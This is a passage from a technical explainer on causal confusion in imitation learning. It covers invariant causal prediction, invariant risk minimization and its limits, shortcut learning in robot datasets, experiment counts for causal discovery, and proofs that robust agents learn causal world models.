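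Varied training data helps only if the shortcut itself varies. Recordings of one car model in a hundred cities all show the same dashboard, so the light rule still takes 20 bits. Manufacturers may also follow a convention, such as a red lamp in the instrument panel. If a single 200-bit description of that lamp covers every model, adding models doesn't make the light rule longer.

The calculation also assumes that the learner knows which car model each frame comes from. If the dashboard is in view, the learner can identify the model from the image, and the shortcut becomes a lookup table that recognizes the model and then checks the right patch of the image. If recognizing a model takes another 30 bits, each entry takes 50 bits, and the table is as long as the causal rule at 40 models. With fewer than 40, the table is shorter and fits every training frame, but it has no entry for a new model.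 Developers can detect this failure by testing on car models held out of training. Randomly held-out frames would not reveal it, because they would all come from models in the table.

If nothing in the image reveals the environment, the learner has to use one rule for all the cars. Suppose the lamp comes on during braking in 90% of the recordings and goes off in the other 10%. The light rule is then wrong on 10% of frames. Correcting these errors takes 0.47 bits per frame, so the obstacle rule needs fewer bits in total after about 4,200 frames. If the two kinds of lamp are equally common, the light is useless as a predictor.

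In Marty and colleagues' colored-digit experiments, more data also led the networks to rely less on color, which did not reveal the environment, and more on the watermarks, which did. Adding environments can increase the penalty on the shortcut whether or not the input reveals the environment, but when it does, the learner has a way to keep using the shortcut.

### Invariant causal prediction

So far the learner has only compared total lengths. It can also use the environment labels directly and look for a relation that stays the same everywhere. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. If a set of variables contains all the direct causes of a target, then the distribution of the target given those variables should not change when something alters other parts of the system. The procedure has three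 steps:

1. For each subset of the candidate variables, test whether the target depends on that subset in the same way in every environment.
2. Keep all the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

In this example, two cars have the same driver and two candidate variables, obstacle and light. In car A, an obstacle appears on 5% of frames and the light always matches the brakes. In car B, an obstacle appears on 2% of frames, and a faulty switch turns the light on in another 2%.

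| Subset | Braking in car A | Braking in car B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variables | 5% of frames | 2% of frames | Fails |
| Light | 100% when on, 0% when off | 50% when on, 0% when off | Fails |
| Obstacle | 100% if present, 0% if absent | 100% if present, 0% if absent | Passes |
| Both | Depends only on the obstacle | Depends only on the obstacle | Passes |

The only variable in both passing subsets is the obstacle, so the method reports it as a cause.

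The method comes with a guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then the reported set Ŝ and the true set of causes S\* satisfy

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The true set of causes passes with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the intersection of all passing sets contains only true causes. The method may therefore miss causes, but it rarely reports a false one. With data from a single environment, the empty set passes because there is no other environment to compare it with, so the method reports no causes, even with ten million frames.

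Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data on gene activity, some from ordinary observations and some from experiments in which researchers knocked out other genes. The activity of one gene varied much more in the knockout data. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene passed the test as a possible cause of the first.

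The guarantee holds only if no environment changes how the target responds to its causes. If the driver of car B is more cautious and brakes for distant pedestrians, the link between obstacle and braking changes too, and the obstacle fails the test even though it causes braking. Dividing recordings by driver therefore breaks this condition, though it is a natural choice for engineers. Peters and colleagues allow an analyst to split one dataset by a variable that the target does not influence. In the car example, the analyst could split by weather but not by the brake light, which is an effect of braking. A random split is valid but useless, since both halves have the same distribution. The analysis also mostly assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and the candidates.

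The number of subsets is another difficulty. Twenty candidate variables have more than a million, and each additional variable doubles that. With camera images, the candidates would be pixels, and no pixel causes the driver to brake. Someone would first have to supply a variable such as "obstacle," which is the part that took 2,000 bits to describe.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to remove that requirement by making the network learn the variables itself. Their method, IRM, looks for a representation Φ of the input such that the same classifier *w* on top of it is the best possible one in every training environment:

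$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

Here *R*<sup>e</sup> is the average loss in environment *e*. Reweighting the environments does not achieve this, as the paper's first example shows. A cause *X*<sub>1</sub> produces a target *Y*, and *Y* produces an effect *X*<sub>2</sub>. The noise in *X*<sub>1</sub> and *Y* has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictor gives the effect a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Any weighted mixture of the two environments gives a coefficient between these, so no weighting removes the effect from the predictor. A predictor that uses only the cause has a coefficient of 1 in both environments.

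The exact problem is too hard to solve for large networks, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Φ now gives the final score, and *w* is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment *e*. If it would, the model's predictions are underconfident or overconfident in that environment, and the training objective adds a penalty. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy.

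They tested the method on colored digits, in the task that Marty and colleagues later adapted. Color matched the label on 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, while digit shape matched it on 75% in both. A rule that predicts the label from color with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so the method penalizes it in both. A rule that predicts the label from shape with 75% confidence receives no penalty. Since color predicts better overall, the penalty weight λ has to exceed about 20 before a rule based only on shape scores better than any rule based only on color.

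In the test environment, color matched the label on only 10% of images. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM gave 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given only grayscale images reached 73.0% in the test, so IRM came close to the accuracy possible without color, but only with lower accuracy in the training environments.

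### How many environments are enough

Two environments can be enough to rule out a single shortcut, such as color, but a combination of several shortcuts can still look invariant. Consider a car with two lamps. In environment A, the first lamp matches the driver's action 80% of the time and the second 90%, and in environment B these figures are reversed. Each lamp alone fails the invariance test because its reliability changes between environments. But a rule that counts how many lamps are on passes, because it is equally reliable in both. If braking and not braking are equally common and the lamps err independently, the driver is braking 97% of the time when both lamps are on, in A as well as in B. This rule may even predict better than the causal rule if the camera misses some of the driver's reasons for braking, but it fails in a third environment where both lamps are faulty.

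Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out the general condition for a linear model with unlimited data. Let *E* be the number of environments and *d*<sub>e</sub> the number of features whose relation to the label varies between them. If

$$E > d_e$$

then IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features. If *E* ≤ *d*<sub>e</sub>, its solution relies on the varying features, and a predictor that uses nothing else can even have a lower training loss than the causal one. Ten traces of the driver's last action would therefore require at least eleven suitably different environments. An image may contain thousands of such features.

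In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly minimizes the IRM objective and is almost identical to the ideal predictor on the training distribution. In environments sufficiently unlike the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on almost every input. If the shortcuts are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this predictor.

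Even when there are enough environments to determine the right predictor, a learning method may not find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example with two binary features in which two environments determine the right predictor, but a restricted form of IRM accepts others. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show that in some cases an exhaustive search could find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, if a related problem is as hard as they assume. In one of their settings, halving a measure of how much the environments differ quadruples the data needed from each.

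If a network memorizes the training examples and predicts each one with near certainty, changing the scale of its scores barely affects the loss in any environment, so the penalty almost vanishes. A light rule with a memorized list of exceptions would then look invariant.

### Invariance methods in recent tests

The most favorable recent results come from Grunenwald and colleagues, who tested IRM on text. They added a shortcut to each of three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film plots) in three ways. In one version, they inserted a word that matched the label on 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test. For the book reviews, ordinary training scored 81.4% on familiar data and 11.7% on the test, while IRM scored 75.8% and 67.2%. Across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, IRM scored 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points higher on the test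 and 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on familiar data. Even a small difference between the training environments often helped, but IRM had no advantage when there was no difference.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also helped with a correlation that already existed in the data. On biographies from ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79% when the experimenters reversed the link between gender and profession.

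The method was less successful when the shortcut was an actor's name inserted into a film review. A moderate penalty raised test accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

These tests suited IRM because the experimenters built environments in which the shortcut's strength differed, and in most of the tests they then reversed the shortcut completely. They also froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top, which leaves little room for memorizing. IRM's advantage tends to disappear when researchers use existing environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a study of language inference in which IRM gave little benefit when the environments were genres of text, and more when the researchers constructed environments with different amounts of a known bias.

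Results on broader benchmarks are less encouraging. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that well-tuned ordinary training has been hard to beat on several of them. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ordinary training and CORAL, a method that makes the distribution of features similar across environments. On OfficeHome, pictures of everyday objects in different styles, ordinary training scored 67.1% and CORAL 67.3%. On TerraIncognita, wildlife photographs from several locations, ordinary training scored 49.0% and CORAL 41.6%, although earlier published figures had put CORAL slightly ahead.

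Arjovsky and colleagues explained that making a network's features look alike across environments can go wrong when a real cause is more common in one environment than in another. City streets have more obstacles than highways, for example, so a network trained this way may discard information about obstacles.

Lopez-Paz, who also worked on IRM, describes the method as doubly underspecified, because a learner sees only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each. There is also no general recipe for choosing environments. Someone who suspects the dashboard light can collect recordings from cars in which it behaves differently, but without that suspicion they may divide the recordings by city and learn nothing about the light.

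### Robot data that come in separate pieces

Large robot datasets are varied, but often in ways that create shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Of about 182,000 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset. When the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

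They model the problem with two variables. Let *u* be something that matters for the task, such as the object to pick up, and *v* something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Two sub-datasets each supply half of the data, and within each one *u* and *v* are independent. The sub-datasets have no objects and no viewpoints in common. The researchers measure correlation by normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the variables are independent and 1 if each determines the other:

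$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

*C* is the total variety within the sub-datasets, in bits. The formula follows in two steps. The viewpoint identifies which sub-dataset a demonstration comes from and so gives exactly one bit of information about the object, which means *I*(*u*,*v*) = 1. Mixing two separate halves adds one bit to the average entropy of each variable, so *H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*) = *C*/2 + 2.

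With one object and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, *C* is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints in each, *C* is 8 and the correlation falls to 1/3. Variety within separate sub-datasets weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because the viewpoint still provides one bit of information about the object, enough for a policy to rule out half of the objects.

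Overlap between sub-datasets can remove the correlation between object and viewpoint. If *O* measures how much the sub-datasets share, from 0 to 4, Xing and colleagues give (4 − *O*)/(*C* + 4 − *O*) as an upper limit on the correlation, which reaches zero when they share everything. Their proof works if the shared objects and viewpoints are equally common in both sub-datasets, but not in general. Suppose 99% of one sub-dataset shows a banana and 99% of it uses the left camera, while 99% of the other shows a watermelon and 99% of it uses the right camera. Every object and viewpoint occurs in both, so the limit is zero, but the actual correlation is 0.86.

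### A third object that connects two viewpoints

Xing and colleagues tested the effect of overlap on a real robot arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π<sub>0</sub>, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, with 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They then swapped the cameras and gave the policy ten trials in each condition. People watched the videos and scored how far the robot followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (clearly).

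| Training data | Success rate with cameras swapped | Reliance on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0.75 | 0 |
| With artificial images of the other viewpoint | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Even with the third object, the policy never saw the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left during training, so the data contained no direct counterexample to the shortcut. A rule that follows the instruction for the third object and the viewpoint for the other two would have fit all the data. But such a rule depends on the instruction anyway, so "do what the instruction asks" is probably the shorter description. If so, a preference for simplicity favored the causal rule here. Xing and colleagues instead explain the result by overlap. If the third object makes up half of each sub-dataset, the correlation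 between object and viewpoint falls from 1 to 0.4.

The test was small, and the comparison did not add the same number of demonstrations from a single viewpoint, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Simulations with three policies support the explanation, since reliance on the viewpoint generally fell when sub-datasets were more varied internally and differed less from each other. However, more object positions did not help a policy that received no language instructions.

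Making the data more diverse by adding viewpoints could also make generalization worse. In one simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, and the policy's success rate on new combinations fell to zero. When five tasks share each of two viewpoints, the formula gives a correlation of 0.46 between viewpoint and task. With one viewpoint per task, the correlation is 1 because the viewpoint identifies the task exactly.

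Diversity in training data helps when the shortcut varies while the right action stays the same, or when the right action varies while the shortcut stays the same. Filming ten tasks from the same two viewpoints provides this variety, but filming each task from its own viewpoint does not.

Filming every task from every viewpoint is expensive, and each new factor multiplies the number of combinations. Xing and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to hold a factor fixed if they cannot vary it independently. If the camera never moves, the policy cannot use the viewpoint to identify the task, but it may fail when someone moves the camera.

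## Interventions that identify the causal rule

Collecting recordings in which the shortcut varies is slow, and ordinary driving may never produce some combinations of conditions. An engineer can create the missing combinations by controlling the suspected feature, for example by setting the brake light by hand. The driver's response then shows whether the light affects the driver's behavior.

### What do(light) adds to the recordings

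Suppose the light responds within the same frame as the pedal, so the light rule and the obstacle rule agree on every frame of ordinary driving. The mechanic then disconnects the light from the brakes and sets it by a coin flip in each frame. The light no longer depends on the braking or on anything that influences the driver, so if the light and the braking still correlate over many frames, the light must be influencing the driver.

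In the stop-and-go traffic used earlier, the driver brakes on 30% of frames. Once the mechanic makes the light random, a learner that ignores obstacles can do no better than give braking a 30% probability on every frame, so it needs an average of 0.88 bits per frame to encode the driver's actions. The obstacle rule would never make up its 1,980-bit disadvantage without the mechanic, but now it does so in about 2,250 frames, or less than four minutes, because it still predicts every action.

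Altering the light provides evidence only if the driver sees the change. An engineer who edits old recordings to turn the light on or off, but keeps the recorded action as the label, assumes that the driver would have acted the same way.

### Counting experiments for a full causal graph

The mechanic knew which feature to test. Someone with no particular suspicion may want the whole causal graph, and Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments that takes. In each experiment, researchers randomize some of the variables independently and observe the rest. What they learn about a pair of variables depends on which of the two they randomize:

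- **One of them.** If the two stay dependent whatever other variables the researchers account for, the randomized one directly influences the other. If they become independent, either the influence runs the other way or there is no link.
- **Neither.** The data show whether the two are directly linked, but in the worst case not in which direction.
- **Both.** The experiment gives no information about the pair.

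To determine the causal relation between two variables, researchers need to randomize each one without randomizing the other, or to randomize one of them in one experiment and neither in another. If they can randomize only one variable at a time, *N* − 1 experiments are enough for *N* variables. In the worst case they need that many, even if they choose each experiment after seeing the earlier results.

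Randomizing many variables at once reduces the number to

$$\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$$

For example, researchers can label eight variables 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and the third for the third. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomizes one variable but not the other. But all three experiments randomize variable 111, so researchers cannot tell from them whether another variable influences it. A fourth round, in which they observe the variables without randomizing any, resolves this.

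For 1,024 variables, the method needs 11 experiments instead of 1,023. If researchers can randomize at most 16 variables at a time, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula for that case gives 191 experiments.

These counts assume that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, that there are no feedback loops, and that the way researchers select cases does not distort the data. They also assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent, which in practice takes a lot of data. A car's brake light and its driver's view form a feedback loop over time, but treating their values at each moment as separate variables removes it.

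A graph in which every pair of variables has a direct link requires the most experiments. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) shows that, once observation has revealed which variables are linked, about log<sub>2</sub> χ experiments are enough to find the direction of every link, where χ is the number of colors needed to color the graph so that no two linked variables share a color. A chain of 1,000 variables needs two colors, so a single experiment that randomizes every second variable is enough.

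### Why the causes of the action are easier to find

An imitator only has to identify which features influence the expert's action, not how the features influence each other. The action can't influence features the expert has already seen. Three variables can form 25 different causal graphs, but if one is the action and the other two come before it, the action has only four possible sets of causes.

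Eberhardt and colleagues' analysis implies that one experiment can be enough to identify the causes of the expert's action. If researchers randomize every feature and leave the expert free to act, they test the causal direction between each feature and the action. Any feature that still helps predict the action after they account for the others is a cause. With 1,000 features, identifying the full causal graph would take ten experiments.

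That experiment would be hard to run on a road because it would put the expert in random combinations of speed, weather and traffic, many of them dangerous or physically impossible. When researchers must use several smaller interventions to find causes, ignoring the rest of the graph still helps. *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (2023) shows that on random graphs with enough links, the expected number of interventions grows in proportion to the number of direct causes and to a power of log *n*, where *n* is the number of variables.

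### Searching over feature masks

De Haan and colleagues designed a method to correct the causal confusion they had found in imitators. It changes features indirectly, by running policies that rely on different ones. Each policy's actions affect its later observations, so these runs produce situations that the expert's recordings lack. For example, a policy that relies only on the brake light will fail to brake for a pedestrian, which creates a frame with an obstacle and no light.

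The first stage uses only the recordings. A mask *G* is a list of *n* zeros and ones that marks which of the *n* features the policy may use. For each training example, the researchers draw a random mask, set the hidden features to zero, and train the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining features and the mask. The trained network contains 2<sup>n</sup> policies, one for each mask, or 16,384 for the simulated robot Hopper, which has 14 features including the previous action.

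The second stage finds the right mask. If an expert is available to answer questions, it works as follows:

1. Run a mixture of the masked policies and record the states they reach.
2. For each state *x*, measure how much the policies disagree:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_G(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the most disagreement.
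4. Score masks by how well their policies predict those answers, and choose the best.

In the car example, the obstacle policy and the light policy both brake when a frame contains an obstacle and a light, so asking about that frame doesn't help distinguish them. One answer about a frame with an obstacle but no light is enough, because only the obstacle policy brakes there.

If nobody can question the expert, the alternative is to run one masked policy at a time for a whole episode and score it by its total reward. This doesn't require a reward for each step.

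Testing all 2<sup>n</sup> masks would take too long, so both versions assume that each feature adds a fixed amount *w*<sub>i</sub> to a mask's score. They estimate these amounts by linear regression and draw the next masks with probability

$$p(G) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i G_i\Big)$$

This leaves about *n* numbers to learn instead of 2<sup>n</sup>. The assumption could cause the search to miss two features that are useful only together, since neither would raise the score alone.

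### How the repair compares with DAgger and GAIL

De Haan and colleagues compared their method with two others that let the imitator act during training. In DAgger, the learner runs its current policy, the expert labels the states it visits, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network learns to distinguish the policy's runs from the expert's, while the policy trains to make its runs indistinguishable.

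Scoring masks by reward worked best. In MountainCar and Hopper, it came close to the performance of policies trained without the previous action after only tens of episodes. The search selected the true causes and left out the previous action. The previous action did not noticeably harm GAIL, but GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match the reward-based search in Hopper.

Using expert queries to search over masks closed only part of the gap, but it did better than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. This makes sense because DAgger has to collect enough counterexamples to retrain the policy, whereas the mask search only has to choose among existing policies.

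As a control, the researchers ran the network from the first stage with every feature switched on. It did better than ordinary cloning in MountainCar and Hopper but much worse than the full method, so most of the gain came from choosing the mask.

Atari screens do not come with a list of features, so the researchers trained a separate network, a type of variational autoencoder, to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that ideally describe different things. Scoring by reward then removed the harm from showing the previous action in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. In Pong, changing the features that the search had rejected altered the digit showing the previous action but left the ball and paddles in place.

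Expert queries did not work in any of the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. For example, a policy might match most of the expert's answers but miss the few moves that decide a point.

The search also depends on having separate features. To test this, the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each new number mixed position, velocity and the previous action. No mask could then remove the previous action without also removing useful information. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when they scored masks by reward and from −140 to −165 when they used expert queries.

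### Starting the expert in random states

De Haan and colleagues' method needs either an expert who answers questions or a measure of reward. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only demonstrations, but the expert has to begin each one from a random state, so existing recordings from ordinary starting points are not enough.

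The first frame is useful because the expert has not acted yet. In later frames, earlier events have influenced both the features and the expert's actions, so nearly every feature correlates with nearly every action. At the start, the only possible common cause is whatever normally determines the starting conditions, and randomizing the starting state removes its influence.

The method then keeps an observed feature only if at least one variable of the underlying state correlates both with that feature in the first frame and with one of the expert's next few actions. It masks the rest. If drives start with pedestrians at random distances, the distance affects both the view through the windshield and the braking, so the method keeps the view of the pedestrian. The brake light in the first frame is unrelated to the random starting state, so the method masks it in every frame.

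Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with enough demonstrations the method never masks a real cause. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert's policy does not change over time and that the expert reacts only to features that reflect the underlying state. However, the method may also keep a feature that the expert ignores. For example, it would keep a speedometer reading even if the driver never looks at it, because the reading and the driver's braking both depend on the car's speed.

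The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks in which part of the image showed the previous action. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the method masked exactly the right feature and performed almost as well as covering that part of the image by hand. In the robot-arm task Reacher, it clearly beat ordinary cloning but did not match manual covering, probably because the learned features still mixed different parts of the scene. In both tasks the researchers had access to the true state variables, which they would not have on a real road.

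### When the expert sees more than the imitator

All these repairs choose among features the imitator can see. If the expert also relies on something else, there may be no right set to choose. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a drone that films traffic from above. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also uses.

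In the paper's simplified version, the speed *Z*, the tail light *L* and the driver's action *X* each have two possible values, and *Z* and *L* are independent. The right action depends on whether *Z* and *L* match. The expert driver sees both and always earns a reward of 1. For any value of *Z*, the drone's recordings show each action half the time, so a policy that copies those frequencies perfectly chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average, even with unlimited recordings.

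The researchers then prove when imitation is possible from the recordings and a known causal graph. It is possible if some set of visible inputs makes the action and the outcome independent in the graph that remains after deleting every arrow that leaves the action. Cloning the expert from those inputs then reproduces the expert's results. If no such set exists, no method can guarantee this for every system with that graph. The imitator therefore doesn't always need to see everything the expert sees. If the tail light influenced the driver but not the outcome, the drone's recordings would be enough.

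Using more inputs can also make an imitator worse. In another experiment, the imitator could see whether a car in the left lane was braking. That car reacted to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. A policy that reacts to the left car therefore reacts indirectly to the weather, which the expert did not do. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each imitator's reward distribution and the expert's. It was 0.0018 for a policy that used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 for one that also used the left car.

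*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* applies this approach to tasks that last hundreds or thousands of steps. In one, an ant-like robot walks through a maze. The expert has the robot's true heading, but the imitator has only a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns. When the wind changes, an imitator that uses the compass steers the robot into walls.

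Checking every earlier observation at every step is impractical, so the method examines only a window of recent steps. This is valid if influences last for a limited time and the causal structure stays the same. Given the selected inputs, two existing imitation methods that practice in the environment reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded.

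Choosing the right inputs was not enough without a suitable training method, as the results of two older causal methods show:

| Task | Cloning with selected inputs | GAIL with selected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 88.9% of expert | 84.6% of expert |
| Ant, large maze | 71.2% | 13.1% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 30.8% | 0% |

The cloned policy's small errors still compounded on longer routes. The successful methods also had an advantage because the researchers had built the environments and knew their causal graphs, which developers often don't know.

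### Treating one's own actions as interventions

In the earlier cyclist example, a policy mistook its own braking for evidence of something only the driver could see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyzes this kind of mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained only on the expert's choices and their results learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

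The model then has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice *a* as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The same distinction applies after the model has seen a result *o*. If θ is the hidden situation, then

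$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second formula leaves out P(*a* | θ), the evidence about θ that an informed expert's choice of action would have provided. When the model chooses the action itself, it can learn about θ only from the result.

Ortega and colleagues also built a model of an expert who knows which of five slot machines pays best, and let the model play for 20 rounds without giving it that information. When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled on a worse machine. When it treated them as interventions, it tried several machines and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of each of the three runs.

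*Shaking the foundations* proposes training a network to behave this way by letting it act while an expert who knows the hidden situation states what they would have done. The network learns from the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the network's own action. DAgger collects similar labels, but to correct errors in states that the demonstrations did not cover, so a learner that already predicts the expert perfectly gains little from it. When a hidden variable influences the expert, the labels remain necessary no matter how large the network or dataset is.

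Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert in this procedure. If the network chooses a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording may contain that action, but the hidden variable may have had a different value. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence has this problem, so the learner needs assumptions about the hidden variable. The problem becomes small when the observations reveal the variable's value.

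### Interventional evidence that a model does not use

A learner may not use interventional data properly even when it has them. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 5 to 12 variables. In each of the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder made *X* and *Y* correlate negatively, although raising *X* raised *Y*. Each model received a few records from a world and predicted *Y* for several values of do(*X*).

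Xun first varied the share of interventional examples in training while the model read only observational records. More interventional training made the predicted effects larger but did not make their direction more accurate. Xun then trained every model entirely on interventional questions and varied the records it could read:

| Records the model reads | Correct direction | Almost no effect | Reversed direction |
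|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Observational records alone need not reveal the causal direction, so the 29 reversals in the first row do not show that the model ignored evidence. The 19 reversals among the 50 worlds in the second row do show this, because those records included direct interventions on *X*. The four reversals in the last row are about what measurement noise would produce.

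The model in the second row could use interventional records when it had no observational records alongside them. Doubling the number of interventional records did not help, but removing the observational records helped immediately. In another test on 37 worlds, the model got the causal direction right in 31 with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. A model with 930 million parameters, trained on the same mixture, still reversed the direction in 14 of the 44 worlds for which it gave usable answers.

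Xun notes that copying the correlation gives the right direction for most training questions, because few pairs of variables have a strong confounder. Copying is therefore a nearly equivalent shortcut of the kind described earlier. In one training run, the model's predictions of interventions were at first better than its predictions from observation, but became worse as training continued.

The 41 correct answers should be read with caution because every effect in the training and test worlds was positive, so a model could score well by always answering that *X* raises *Y*. On textbook problems with negative effects, the interventional-only model got the direction wrong in 24 of 27. Xun retrained the models on worlds with effects in both directions. Given only interventional records, the new model recovered 74% of the true effect on average in similar worlds, so it had learned to infer the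 direction of an effect. Given both kinds of records, it recovered almost none of the effect.

### What robust behavior implies about the agent

An agent that performs well under enough interventions must have learned something about causes, however it was trained. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this precise for an agent that knows which intervention has taken place and adapts to it without further training. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how far the expected utility of the agent's policy falls below that of the best possible policy.

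"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent has zero regret under every intervention that fixes or transforms a variable's value, such as shifting an object's position, and under random combinations of these interventions, an observer can use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities. The reconstruction includes every variable that influences the utility, and it is possible except in finely tuned environments.

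A simplified driving decision shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose the penalty is 1 for braking when no pedestrian is there and 9 for hitting a pedestrian, so an agent that can't see the road should brake when the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 10%. An observer wants to know whether a school bell brings pedestrians into the road. The observer rings the bell with probability *q* and otherwise keeps the road clear. The chance of a pedestrian is then *q* times P(pedestrian | do(bell)).

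If the agent starts to brake when *q* exceeds 25%, the chance of a pedestrian when the bell rings must be 40%, because 0.25 × 0.4 is 0.1. The observer then repeats the test with the bell silenced. If the agent starts to brake only when *q* exceeds 50%, the chance without the bell is 20%. The observer can therefore infer from the agent's choices alone that the bell doubles the chance of a pedestrian.

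If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the observer can still recover an approximate causal model, with error that grows in proportion to the regret. Weak influences may be missing from its graph. Richens and Everitt confirmed the pattern in 1,000 random simulated environments. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The theorem means that the agent's choices contain the same information as a causal graph, though the agent need not store the graph in any recognizable form. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data and the learner's assumptions don't determine the causal structure, the theorem implies that no training method can guarantee low regret under all these interventions.

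The result requires the agent to do well under interventions on every relevant variable, so passing a test with the brake light does not show that it has the rest of the graph right. The original proof also excludes tasks such as driving, in which the agent's action affects its utility by changing the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the effects of actions, but assumes low average regret instead of low worst-case regret.

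*General agents contain world models* (2025) concludes that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to adapt to new goals in a fixed environment. For example, a self-driving car could learn to reach any address in a city where all dashboards work normally without learning what happens when a mechanic rewires a dashboard light.

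## Changing what the learner prefers or can see

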